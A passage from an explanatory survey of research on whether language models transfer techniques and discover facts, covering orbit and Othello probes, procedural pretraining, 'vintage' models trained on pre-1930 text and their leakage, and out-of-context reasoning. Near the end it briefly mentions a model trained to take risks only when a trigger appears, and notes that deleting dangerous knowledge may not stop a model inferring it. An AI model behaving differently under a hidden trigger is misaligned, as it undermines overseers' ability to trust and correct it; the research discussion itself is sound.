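They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they gave the model 1% of the true forces and had it predict the rest, but its predictions were badly wrong. They repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and analyzed the model's predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. One sample of systems gave a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Four other samples gave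 four different, equally meaningless formulas.

The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the orbit of a planet too light to move its sun gives no clue to that mass, so a sceptic could object that the task was impossible. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force readings from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that the model only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other, and it did no better. Finally, they gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. The same regression recovered Newton's law from this learner's answers every time, which rules out a fault in the regression. But the learner had an advantage, because it was given quantities that the transformer would have had to infer.

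The researchers also ran a small test on three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although models like these can state Newton's law on request. The test can't show whether the models failed to recognise the numbers as forces, or recognised them but miscalculated hundreds of values.

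### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers only one quantity. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues built on the no-free-lunch theorems and measured the model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when many fit the data. If a model has learned Newton's physics, the rules it tends to learn from new data should depend on the bodies' masses, positions and velocities.

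The board game Othello gives the simplest version of the test. Different orders of the same moves can lead to the same board. The experimenters label each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled games, and see how it labels other games. They do this 100 times with new random labels. No single set of answers is right or wrong, but over many copies a pattern should appear. If the model thinks in terms of boards, two games that reach the same board should get the same label from each copy. Write m(x) for the label that a copy gives to game x, and s(x) for the board that the game reaches. The probe has two scores:

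R = probability that m(x) = m(y), given that s(x) = s(y)

D = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(y), given that s(x) ≠ s(y)

Both R and D are needed, because a model that gave every game the same label would score perfectly on R and zero on D. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer with no training on the game. So learning to play legally had not given the model a stronger tendency to reason from the board. When models were asked to reconstruct a board, they often produced a wrong one that had the same legal next moves as the right one. This suggests they had kept only as much of the board as their training task required. The transformer also did badly in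 the orbit version of the test, which uses continuous quantities and compares the model with a learner that has the true state. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

Another result in the same paper shows that something did transfer. The experimenters trained the Othello models on new questions about the board, such as which colour has more pieces. The transformer that had already learned the game answered this question correctly 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the transformer that had not. A model can therefore fail the probe and still carry over a lot of useful knowledge. The probe is a much stricter test because it tests whether the model organises its knowledge around one particular description of the world.

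### Making force appear

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces one reason for the orbit model's failure to the way its data was encoded. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Nothing in a new transformer marks interval 3,500 as closer to 3,501 than to 12, so the model had to learn the geometry of space from scratch. It did so only roughly. When Liu's group examined the trained model's internal representation of the coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without a reliable measure of distance, the model had little chance of finding an inverse-square law.

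They made three changes, using a simplified dataset with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They first replaced the tokens with ordinary continuous numbers. This let small errors build up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off, so they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its errors. The model then predicted orbits better than the token version, but it still did not represent force accurately.

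Finally, Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions the model could see. They examined what it was computing with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of the network's internal signals reproduces a given quantity. When the model saw 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is exact) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it saw only the last two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.9). The model fitted a curve, as Kepler did, when it saw many past positions, but computed something like Newton's force when it saw only two.

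So the earlier failure was not a limit of transformers in general. But the third change comes close to supplying the answer. For short time steps, Newton's physics gives

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given only two positions can calculate the first two terms with simple arithmetic. The only hard part left is the acceleration, which is force per unit of the planet's mass when the sun's mass is fixed. Any such model that predicts well must therefore compute something very like force. Wu and Tegmark's program also used only two past positions, and the formula it found for gravity has the same form.

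Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that locality is a very general assumption, far weaker than building in Newton's laws. That is fair, and someone studying an unknown system could try several memory lengths. But they would need a way to choose among them, and the obvious way is to pick the model that predicts best, which in these experiments was the one with the long memory. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured the ellipse, and preferring the other model required already knowing the physics. The probes have a similar weakness, as Liu's group acknowledges, because one has to know what to look for. Finding force inside a network also doesn't show that the network can use it for a new task. Testing that would require fine-tuning the two-position model to predict forces, as Vafa's group did with their model, and seeing whether it learns from fewer examples than the long-memory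 model.

### Practice on meaningless sequences

In the experiments so far, the source and target domains are both in physics or both in the same game. Two studies from 2026 use a source much farther from the target. They measure whether practice on sequences with no subject matter helps a model learn language, code or mathematics.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained a model on sequences from a relative of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in a 12-by-12 grid has one of ten states, and a rule sets its next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is a small neural network with random settings, and each sequence uses a new one. Memorising old rules is therefore of little use, and the model has to infer the rule from the earlier part of a sequence to predict how the grid will develop. After 164 million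 tokens of this training, the researchers gave the model new token representations and trained it on ordinary text in the usual way.

The models that had practised on grids ended up with 4 to 6% lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, in most comparisons. They also reached an unpractised model's final perplexity with up to 1.6 times less training, even counting the grid tokens. The gains appeared for web text, mathematics and code. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts each, the improvement was tiny but statistically significant, from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, it was larger, from 25.9% to 36.5%.

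This is the strongest study of its kind because of its range of comparisons. Practice on nested brackets, another artificial language, generally helped less than practice on the grids, and so did practice on the same amount of ordinary text. Even ten times as much text helped less than the grids, because a model about to read billions of words gains little from reading slightly more first. The researchers also tried setting the network's starting values to imitate the simple statistics of a trained network, but this didn't help as much as the grids either. When they erased different parts of the network after practice, erasing the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, did the most damage.

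Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, added a control that Lee's group lacked. They trained small models on the output of simple procedures, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, and then repeated the training with each sequence shuffled. Shuffling kept the same symbols but destroyed the order that the procedure had created, and the benefit of the training disappeared. Most of the benefit also disappeared when they shuffled the trained network's weights within each layer. In larger models, adding procedural data equal to 0.1 to 0.3% of the main training set was enough to improve the results. With a few million procedural tokens, a model needed only 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach its usual error, and 67% of the usual amount of code.

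These gains could still be a general improvement, like the one that teachers once expected from Latin. Lee's group found gains on almost every task they tested, and had no control task. The small models in Jiang's study allow a rough check. Practice on a one-dimensional cellular automaton raised accuracy at adding numbers written backwards from 76.4% to 91.0%, while accuracy at recalling an item from a list went from 11.3% to 10.5%. With addition as the related task and recall as the control, the transfer effect is (91.0 − 76.4) − (10.5 − 11.3) = 15.4 percentage points. When the researchers kept only the attention layers, practice at removing duplicates had the opposite effect, raising recall to 88.9% and lowering backwards addition to 54.4%. So different exercises teach different things. However, addition was chosen as the related task after the results were known, and a proper test would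 name the related task in advance.

The skills the models learn are also more basic than a technique like solving the heat equation. They include looking back for an earlier occurrence of a symbol, or working out a rule and continuing to apply it. The two groups disagree about which part of the network holds this knowledge. Lee's group found that most of the benefit came from attention for both web text and code, whereas Jiang's found that for natural language it came mainly from the other large component, the feed-forward layers. The results may differ because the groups used different exercises.

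### From small systems to large ones

A positive result in a small system is more informative than a negative one. Lee's and Jiang's models started from random values and trained on sequences without words, so neither leakage nor elicitation can explain their gains. After procedural training, one of Jiang's code models solved some basic programming problems, while an otherwise identical model without that training solved none in up to 80 attempts. This is good evidence that training on one kind of data can produce abilities that help with another, and nothing about large models rules out the same effect.

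Failures are harder to interpret. The orbit model failed partly because of how its builders divided up space, and a larger model with a better input format might succeed. It was also trained on a single task that never required the idea of force. A language model's training text covers force in bridges, billiards and car crashes as well as planets, so the model may be more likely to learn a representation of force that works for all of them. Vafa's result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model with broad training would also fail. Researchers could test this by training the orbit model on springs, pendulums and collisions too, then repeating the force test.

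Finding the right technique may also become easier or harder with scale. Klenk and Forbus's program, which searched by counting shared terms, usually missed the useful example in a library of seven. A large language model has far more to search through, but it may use a better search method. Experiments that put large models in invented worlds can test this directly.

The size of an effect is the least safe thing to extrapolate. In Lee and colleagues' tests on educational web text, the benefit of the grids grew from 4% for a model with 1.6 billion adjustable numbers to 6% for one with 3 billion. On a different collection of web pages, it fell from 8.6% for their best model with 400 million to 5.8% for the one with 3 billion. Their longest run used 98 billion tokens of text, whereas leading language models train on trillions, and a head start that matters after billions of tokens could be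 negligible after trillions.

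## Language models trained only on old text

A researcher can keep an answer out of a language model's training text by ending that text at a date before anyone had found the answer. For example, a model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier could not produce general relativity by recall, because Einstein did not complete the theory until 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls such systems "vintage" language models, using Owain Evans's term.

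The 1911 example comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who thinks it could test whether an AI system is truly general. He described it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?", 2026), which draws on Philip Ball's 2026 feature in *Nature*. The Einstein test is a more formal version. A committee picks a past breakthrough and gathers what people knew just before it. The committee states the problem scientists faced at the time and supplies the result of any experiment that was possible then. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one. It is hard to state the problem without hinting at the solution, because the committee knows which facts turned out to matter.

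General relativity is a good choice for studying transfer because Einstein described gravity with the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had worked out in the nineteenth century for their own purposes. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read about the geometry and about gravity, but not about the link between them. However, its training text would also contain every other technique of the period, so if the model succeeded, the experimenter would still have to find out which technique it had used.

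Two designs use modern models and are cheaper than training one from scratch. One is to tell the model to answer as if it were 1911. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. The other is to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms and ask modern models to reconstruct the solutions. But a model trained on many accounts of Einstein's thought experiment about a falling man may recognise it however it is described.

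### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation.

There were no digital computers in 1930, so programming should be new to talkie. To test whether vintage models could learn it, Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises in the programming language Python. Each prompt gave a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then described a new one to write. They tested pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing size and measured pass@100, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than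 their modern counterparts, which had been trained on a great deal of code, but their scores rose slowly and steadily with model size.

One of the successes involved a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If a letter's position is a number from 0 to 25, the two functions are

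encode: (position + 5) mod 26

decode: (position − 5) mod 26

The model copied the first function and changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, since books from before 1931 explain both ciphers and subtraction. But a model that copied the example and varied one symbol at random could also make this change at least once in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model made equally small but wrong changes.

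All the correct programs were either one line long or small edits of an example, as one would expect from a learner whose entire knowledge of Python comes from the prompt. It can imitate the forms it has just seen, but it has had no practice in combining them, and a mistake anywhere ruins the program. Suppose a model gets each line right one time in five, independently of the others. In 100 attempts, it will almost certainly solve a one-line exercise. For a four-line exercise, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 15%. For an eight-line exercise, that chance falls to about 0.03%. So pass@100 can be low even if the model has learned something about each line.

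The Python test bears more directly on transfer than general relativity does, because the target domain is clearly new and the experimenter controls how much of it the model sees. But the modern twin is not an adequate control for transfer, because all of its training text differs from talkie's. A better control would be a second vintage model trained on the same text as talkie without, for example, the material on ciphers. If talkie beat that model only on cipher exercises, the advantage would have come from the old books on ciphers.

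### Modern physics from text before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something much closer to Hassabis's proposal. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. To see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity, he described observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain and asked the model to explain them. These included radioactive decay, the spectrum of light from hot objects, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. For general relativity, he gave it Einstein's thought experiment in which a person inside a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

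Zhang reports that the model failed in most cases. Its sentences were plausible and in the language of the period, but they mostly imitated old texts and didn't reflect how the phenomena were related. There were some exceptions. In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets, or quanta.

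The model's answer is less close to Einstein's explanation than it looks, because Einstein's also requires the energy of each packet to rise with the frequency of the light, and independent pulses don't imply this. The idea was also not new in 1900. Newton had thought that light consisted of particles, and in the 1890s George Stokes proposed that X-rays were irregular pulses in the ether. A training set of nineteenth-century physics may well include both ideas. The cutoff guarantees that the training text excludes Einstein's work, but an answer that resembles his can still come from earlier work.

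Hla's prompts also supplied part of the solution. In 1900 physicists had many small puzzles and no list of the ones that would overturn their theories. Because the prompt presented the photoelectric effect as a contradiction, the model did not have to pick it out. If there were 1,000 puzzles, choosing one would take about 10 bits of information, as in the earlier calculation about procedures. The prompt about the lift supplied even more, because it contained the premise that Zahavy thinks a language model could not form, and the model only had to work out the consequences.

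The later training narrowed the search further. After the general text, the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists training on physics texts, then on physics questions and answers, and finally reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning about contradictions such as the photoelectric effect. Telling a good explanation of that effect from a bad one requires some twentieth-century physics. When the scorer rewards answers that mention lumps of energy, the model moves towards such answers, so the physics of 1905 can enter the model without appearing in any document. Hla also chose the version from the point in training where its evaluation score was highest, which tends to overstate a model's ability.

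This would be a fairer test if the experimenter rewarded the model only for resolving contradictions that physicists had resolved before 1900, such as the puzzles that led to the conservation of energy, and then tested it on contradictions from after 1900. The scorer would need no later knowledge to assign the rewards. Success would show that a technique for resolving contradictions had carried over from one part of physics to another.

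### How later facts get into old text

All this assumes that the training text contains nothing written after the cutoff date. Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed. It named Franklin Roosevelt and listed parts of the New Deal, which began in 1933. The model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang mentions that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

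Some of these facts come from modern documents catalogued under the wrong date, and others from old books with an introduction or footnotes added later. Levine and colleagues had tried to remove such documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes two leaks of later text into training data and identifies their likely sources. The model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens, mostly from books in Harvard's library. It could output the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because the corpus included later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. Those volumes passed the date filter because the library's main date for a multi-volume publication can be the year of the first volume. An earlier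 version of the model could output information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

This kind of error is especially worrying for tests of scientific discovery. Scientific journals also appear in many volumes, and several that published early twentieth-century physics were founded long before then. If a catalogue gives only a journal's founding date, the volumes most likely to get past the filter include those that report the discoveries being tested.

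Modern knowledge can also enter through the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Common words get their own token, so a tokenizer built from modern text might have a single token for "photon". A vintage model that used it would start with a sign that this string of letters matters. Luo and colleagues therefore built a tokenizer from their old corpus. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models of scientific text with a different cutoff for each year, has a separate tokenizer for each one.

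Scanned pages pose a harder problem. Older programs that turn them into text make many mistakes. Newer programs, built on language models, make fewer, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. An experimenter who wants cleaner text may therefore have to accept more leakage.

After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to hold a conversation, and the easiest way is to use a modern model as the teacher. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then had one version of Anthropic's Claude grade talkie's answers, and used conversations with another for the last stage of training. After this process, a smaller version of talkie spoke in numbered lists like those in a web article. Luo's group set a stricter rule for its training examples, in which every answer could use only words from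 a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote some of the questions.

### Measuring leakage

To measure how well a model keeps to its cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Their first measure, which builds on one that Levine and colleagues used, is how surprising the model finds a description of each event:

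surprisingness = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ (length in bytes)

In English, a byte is roughly one letter. Before its conversational training, talkie's average surprise was 1.14 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. Over a 60-letter description, that difference adds up to 28 bits, making the later description about 270 million times less probable. The vintage models' surprise began to rise around their own cutoffs, while the surprise of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed nearly flat, so later events are not simply harder for every model to predict.

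But an average over hundreds of events can't reveal a few leaked facts, so Luo and colleagues also gave the models descriptions of events and asked when each one happened and what it was. They used 1,744 events that a small modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could answer correctly, and had the same model mark the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the information.

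| Model, after conversational training | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Earlier events recalled (relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (larger training set) | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A model that remembers little will also recall little of what has leaked, so the low scores in the last two columns may understate leakage. Luo and colleagues note that a low score on later events means something only if the model can recall earlier ones. Dividing the relaxed score for later events by the relaxed score for earlier ones gives a rough correction. If leaked facts are as easy to recall as other facts, about 1.7% of later events had leaked into talkie's training text and 3.0% into TypewriterLM's.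 The true figures are probably higher, because a leaked fact usually appears in fewer documents. The scores rest on only about nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, so they don't show which corpus has less leakage.

For a test of discovery, the overall rate of leakage matters less than whether the corpus contains the discovery being tested. A single misdated textbook on relativity would spoil Hassabis's test but barely change the scores on Wikipedia's events. An experimenter would have to search the corpus for the discovery's vocabulary, its equations and the names of the people who made it. Even that search would miss an account in unfamiliar words, or hints scattered over many documents that a model might piece together. But leakage can only make a model look better than it is, so it cannot explain a failure.

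### Whether the failures mean much

According to Zhang, the evidence from vintage models suggests that AI is still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's. But there is a lot of evidence that these particular models are too weak for us to learn much from them about AI in general.

Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Before its physics training, GPT-1900 got 23.9% right. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Talkie got 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters as Talkie, got 51.6%. GPT-1900's poor grasp of school science made it unlikely to find general relativity, whether or not language models can transfer techniques.

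Part of this gap comes from the language of the tests. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, GPT-1900 trailed Qwen3-4B by about 34 percentage points on questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the questions in 1800s prose, the gap fell to 18 points. Similarly, Levine and colleagues found that removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved talkie's deficit against its modern twin. The two models were about equally good at understanding language and handling numbers.

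Vintage models even have trouble with their own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie did best in every category when models were compared by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. But in a further comparison, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which learned about the past mostly from modern text. Talkie seems to have learned the style of its period much better than the facts.

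Noise in the training text is one cause. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on old texts that an ordinary scanning program had transcribed. With the same amount of computation, these models learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%.

A model trained on an English corpus may also lack the technique it is supposed to transfer. Talkie's corpus is almost entirely in English, and so is TypewriterLM's, which leans towards American books. Much of the physics that Einstein read was in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published in French their account of the calculus he needed for general relativity. GPT-1900 also had to fit the problem and all its reasoning into 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words.

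So GPT-1900's failures are very weak evidence against transfer. But the same objection could excuse any failure unless someone says in advance what would count as a strong enough model. A modern twin of the same size can help set that standard. If the twin, whose training text covers light quanta, can use them to solve problems about the photoelectric effect, then a model of that size is large enough to hold and apply the idea. If the vintage model can also apply the idea once someone explains it, but never proposes it in thousands of attempts, then it lacks the ability to find the idea, and its size and noisy text are poor explanations for the failure.

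Larger vintage models would also help, but they have been slow to arrive. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest of its kind. Levine's group estimates that it can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. In *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* ("How to build a historical language model resistant to anachronisms"), however, Wilkowski (2026) thinks there is still too little ready-to-use text for really large models.

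They may both be right, because most old text needs a lot of work before anyone can train a model on it. Zittrain and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released 242 billion tokens from Harvard's public-domain books, in more than 250 languages. Luo and colleagues selected suitable English books from before 1914, discarded the badly scanned ones, and had about 53 billion tokens left. The supply of text from before 1914 is finite, so getting more will eventually require a later cutoff.

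A later cutoff would solve several of these problems. Text from recent decades is plentiful, and most of it has no scanning errors because it was digital from the start. *SciTBERT* already has versions that end in 2015 and 2018, although they are small models that fill in missing words and cannot write an argument. Experimenters could test a large model with a 2015 cutoff on discoveries made since then. If they chose discoveries that used a method already well known in another field, this would test transfer better than relativity does. They would have to check text from the years just before the cutoff especially carefully, because researchers often circulate an idea in talks, drafts and grant proposals long before they publish it.

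## Facts inferred from scattered training documents

A date cutoff excludes whole documents, but a model can still infer a fact from pieces of evidence scattered across the documents that remain. If a developer tries to hide the location of a surprise party from a model by deleting every document that names the venue, the model may still work it out from the guests' train tickets and taxi receipts. Similarly, deleting every document that states a piece of dangerous knowledge may not keep a model from inferring it.

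In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a language model can infer an unstated fact from hints spread over many training documents, then use it with none of the hints in the prompt. They named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. The experiments test whether a model can discover facts, but they reveal little about whether it can carry a technique to a new domain, because the models had already learned the geography and arithmetic they needed.

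### An unnamed city

The researchers gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short questions and answers for each city, all about its distance or direction from places that kept their real names. Paris, for example, became City 50337, which was 2,300 km from Istanbul, 9,000 km from Seoul and 10,200 km from Lima.

Each distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle. If the known place has latitude φ₁ and longitude λ₁, and R is the Earth's radius, a distance d means that the hidden latitude φ and longitude λ satisfy

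cos(d/R) = sin φ sin φ₁ + cos φ cos φ₁ cos(λ − λ₁)

Two such circles cross at no more than two points, and a third usually picks out one of them, so three training examples can identify Paris even though no single one does. The researchers added noise to the distances so the model could not match them to figures it had memorised in pretraining. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, since a list of near neighbours would have made the task trivial.

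After training, the researchers asked the models what City 50337 was, without giving distances in the prompt or letting them write out their reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned models, the answer was the right city 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. A model that often answered "Paris" regardless of the code name would sometimes be right, so the researchers also measured how often the models gave the same answers for the other code names. The scores for the correct code names were consistently higher than this baseline.

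### The other tasks

Treutlein's group built five tasks of this kind.

| Task | Each training example | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction from a hidden city | Which city it is | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | How often it lands heads | Low accuracy, but some sensitivity to the bias |
| Functions | An input and output of a named function | The function's definition | 43% probability on a correct definition (baseline 3%) |
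| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Both functions | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value (guessing gives 50%) |

The coin task needs the most evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were bad at stating the bias outright, but the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. This worked for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

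In the functions task, the models could define simple rules such as x + 14, and even x + 883, but struggled with rules that both multiply and add, such as 5x + 3, and with combining two functions. The mixture task removed the names, leaving the model no label to attach its knowledge to, and scores were low. Results also varied widely with the wording of the question and between rounds of training.

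GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks Treutlein and colleagues gave it, and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, gave similar results on parity learning. All three models are long out of date. At the time, the researchers thought it unlikely that models could infer scattered facts in cases that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat later found a related effect in a newer model. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics answers with a left- or right-wing slant, and its views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same direction. The model had picked up an attitude that the training answers implied, but an attitude is not a fact with a right answer, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than the hidden city experiment.

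### The same evidence in the prompt

Treutlein's group also put up to 200 training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt. The model did worse than the fine-tuned versions on all five tasks, and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The comparison was uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, and the researchers did not let the model write out its reasoning. Still, the fine-tuned model probably made the inference during training, because a model that cannot identify Paris from distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them when asked.

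Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, should do better with evidence in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that required learning a hidden structure from the prompt and then using it for something new. Many did much better than open models that don't reason this way, but none solved the tasks completely.

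For other kinds of fact, putting the information in the prompt works better than training on it. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that train on a sentence such as "Plato taught Aristotle" and then cannot say who taught Aristotle, although they can when the sentence is in the prompt. The two results are compatible because training is good at averaging thousands of noisy measurements about one name, while a prompt is good for drawing an obvious conclusion from a single sentence.

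### Reasoning or association

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines OOCR as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the model's context window. He allows that some of it may happen during training. However, the word "reasoning" may overstate what the model does.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris, which included its food and its distance from Seoul, but it did not associate the name City 50337 with any city. An adjustment that links the name to Paris improves the model's predictions of the distances to Istanbul, Seoul and Lima, while a link to Lagos improves some and worsens others. After thousands of small adjustments, the link to Paris is the strongest, and the model can answer questions about City 50337 as it would about Paris. On this reading, the training algorithm searched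 for the right city, and the model gained only a new name for something it already knew. On the rival reading, the model learns during training to work out the answer from the evidence.

Two studies from 2025 favour the first of these accounts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained only the numbers that represent an invented word and left the rest of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, unchanged. In one case, the training examples paired requests that used the word with deliberately wrong answers. When the researchers asked what the word meant, the model described answers with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", though it had never seen a definition. Over seven concepts, the invented words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way to the training examples on average, and the model's own descriptions, used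 in place of the words, moved it 83%. Since nothing else in the network had changed, the model must have been able to describe the concept before the training.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on the larger Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned a single layer and examined what this added to the network's internal signals. The additions had almost the same direction at every token, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, and added it to the signals wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned every layer instead, the model almost never inferred the hidden city or function, probably because it overfitted to the training questions.

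These results don't show that the model simply learned the code name as a synonym for the real name. The vectors that Wang's group trained had little in common with the difference between the signals for the two names, and repeating the training gave different vectors. GPT-3.5 also probably had no ready-made concept of x + 883, so training must have been able to assemble one from addition and a number.

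In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of association by fine-tuning five open models on facts about invented people, giving a city and a language for some and only a city for the rest. The models could supply the missing languages, and could often do the same for pairings that make no sense, such as a country and a programming language. The researchers count the latter answers as hallucination produced by the same mechanism as the former. But in the training data, everyone from a given country whose programming language was stated used the same one, so a careful reasoner might make the same guess.

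A better version of the test would include a reason to distrust the pattern, such as a document saying that one company had hired all the programmers and told them which programming language to use. A model that reasons should then stop extending the pattern to other people from that country, while one relying only on association would continue to do so.

Models also absorb more from sources whose claims agree with the rest of their training data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains this as an inference about which sources are reliable. Although that sounds more like reasoning, training could attach the concept "reliable", which the model already has, to a source's name just as it attaches Paris to City 50337.

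The most direct test would be to find a task where ordinary fine-tuning succeeds and the best steering vector fails. Wang and colleagues tried a promising task in which a model took risks only when a trigger appeared and then had to report that it had a trigger. Neither method produced accurate reports, so the test was inconclusive. Another test would hide something the model has no concept for. If City 50337 were a point in the empty Pacific, the answers of a model that could only link names to familiar places would shift towards the nearest island, while a model that had worked out the coordinates could give distances to places outside the training data.

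Either way, "City 50337 is Paris" is a discovery in the sense defined earlier. But if the association account is right, the model can discover only things it can already represent. Forming the kind of new premise Zahavy has in mind would be a different achievement.

### Deleting what a model might learn

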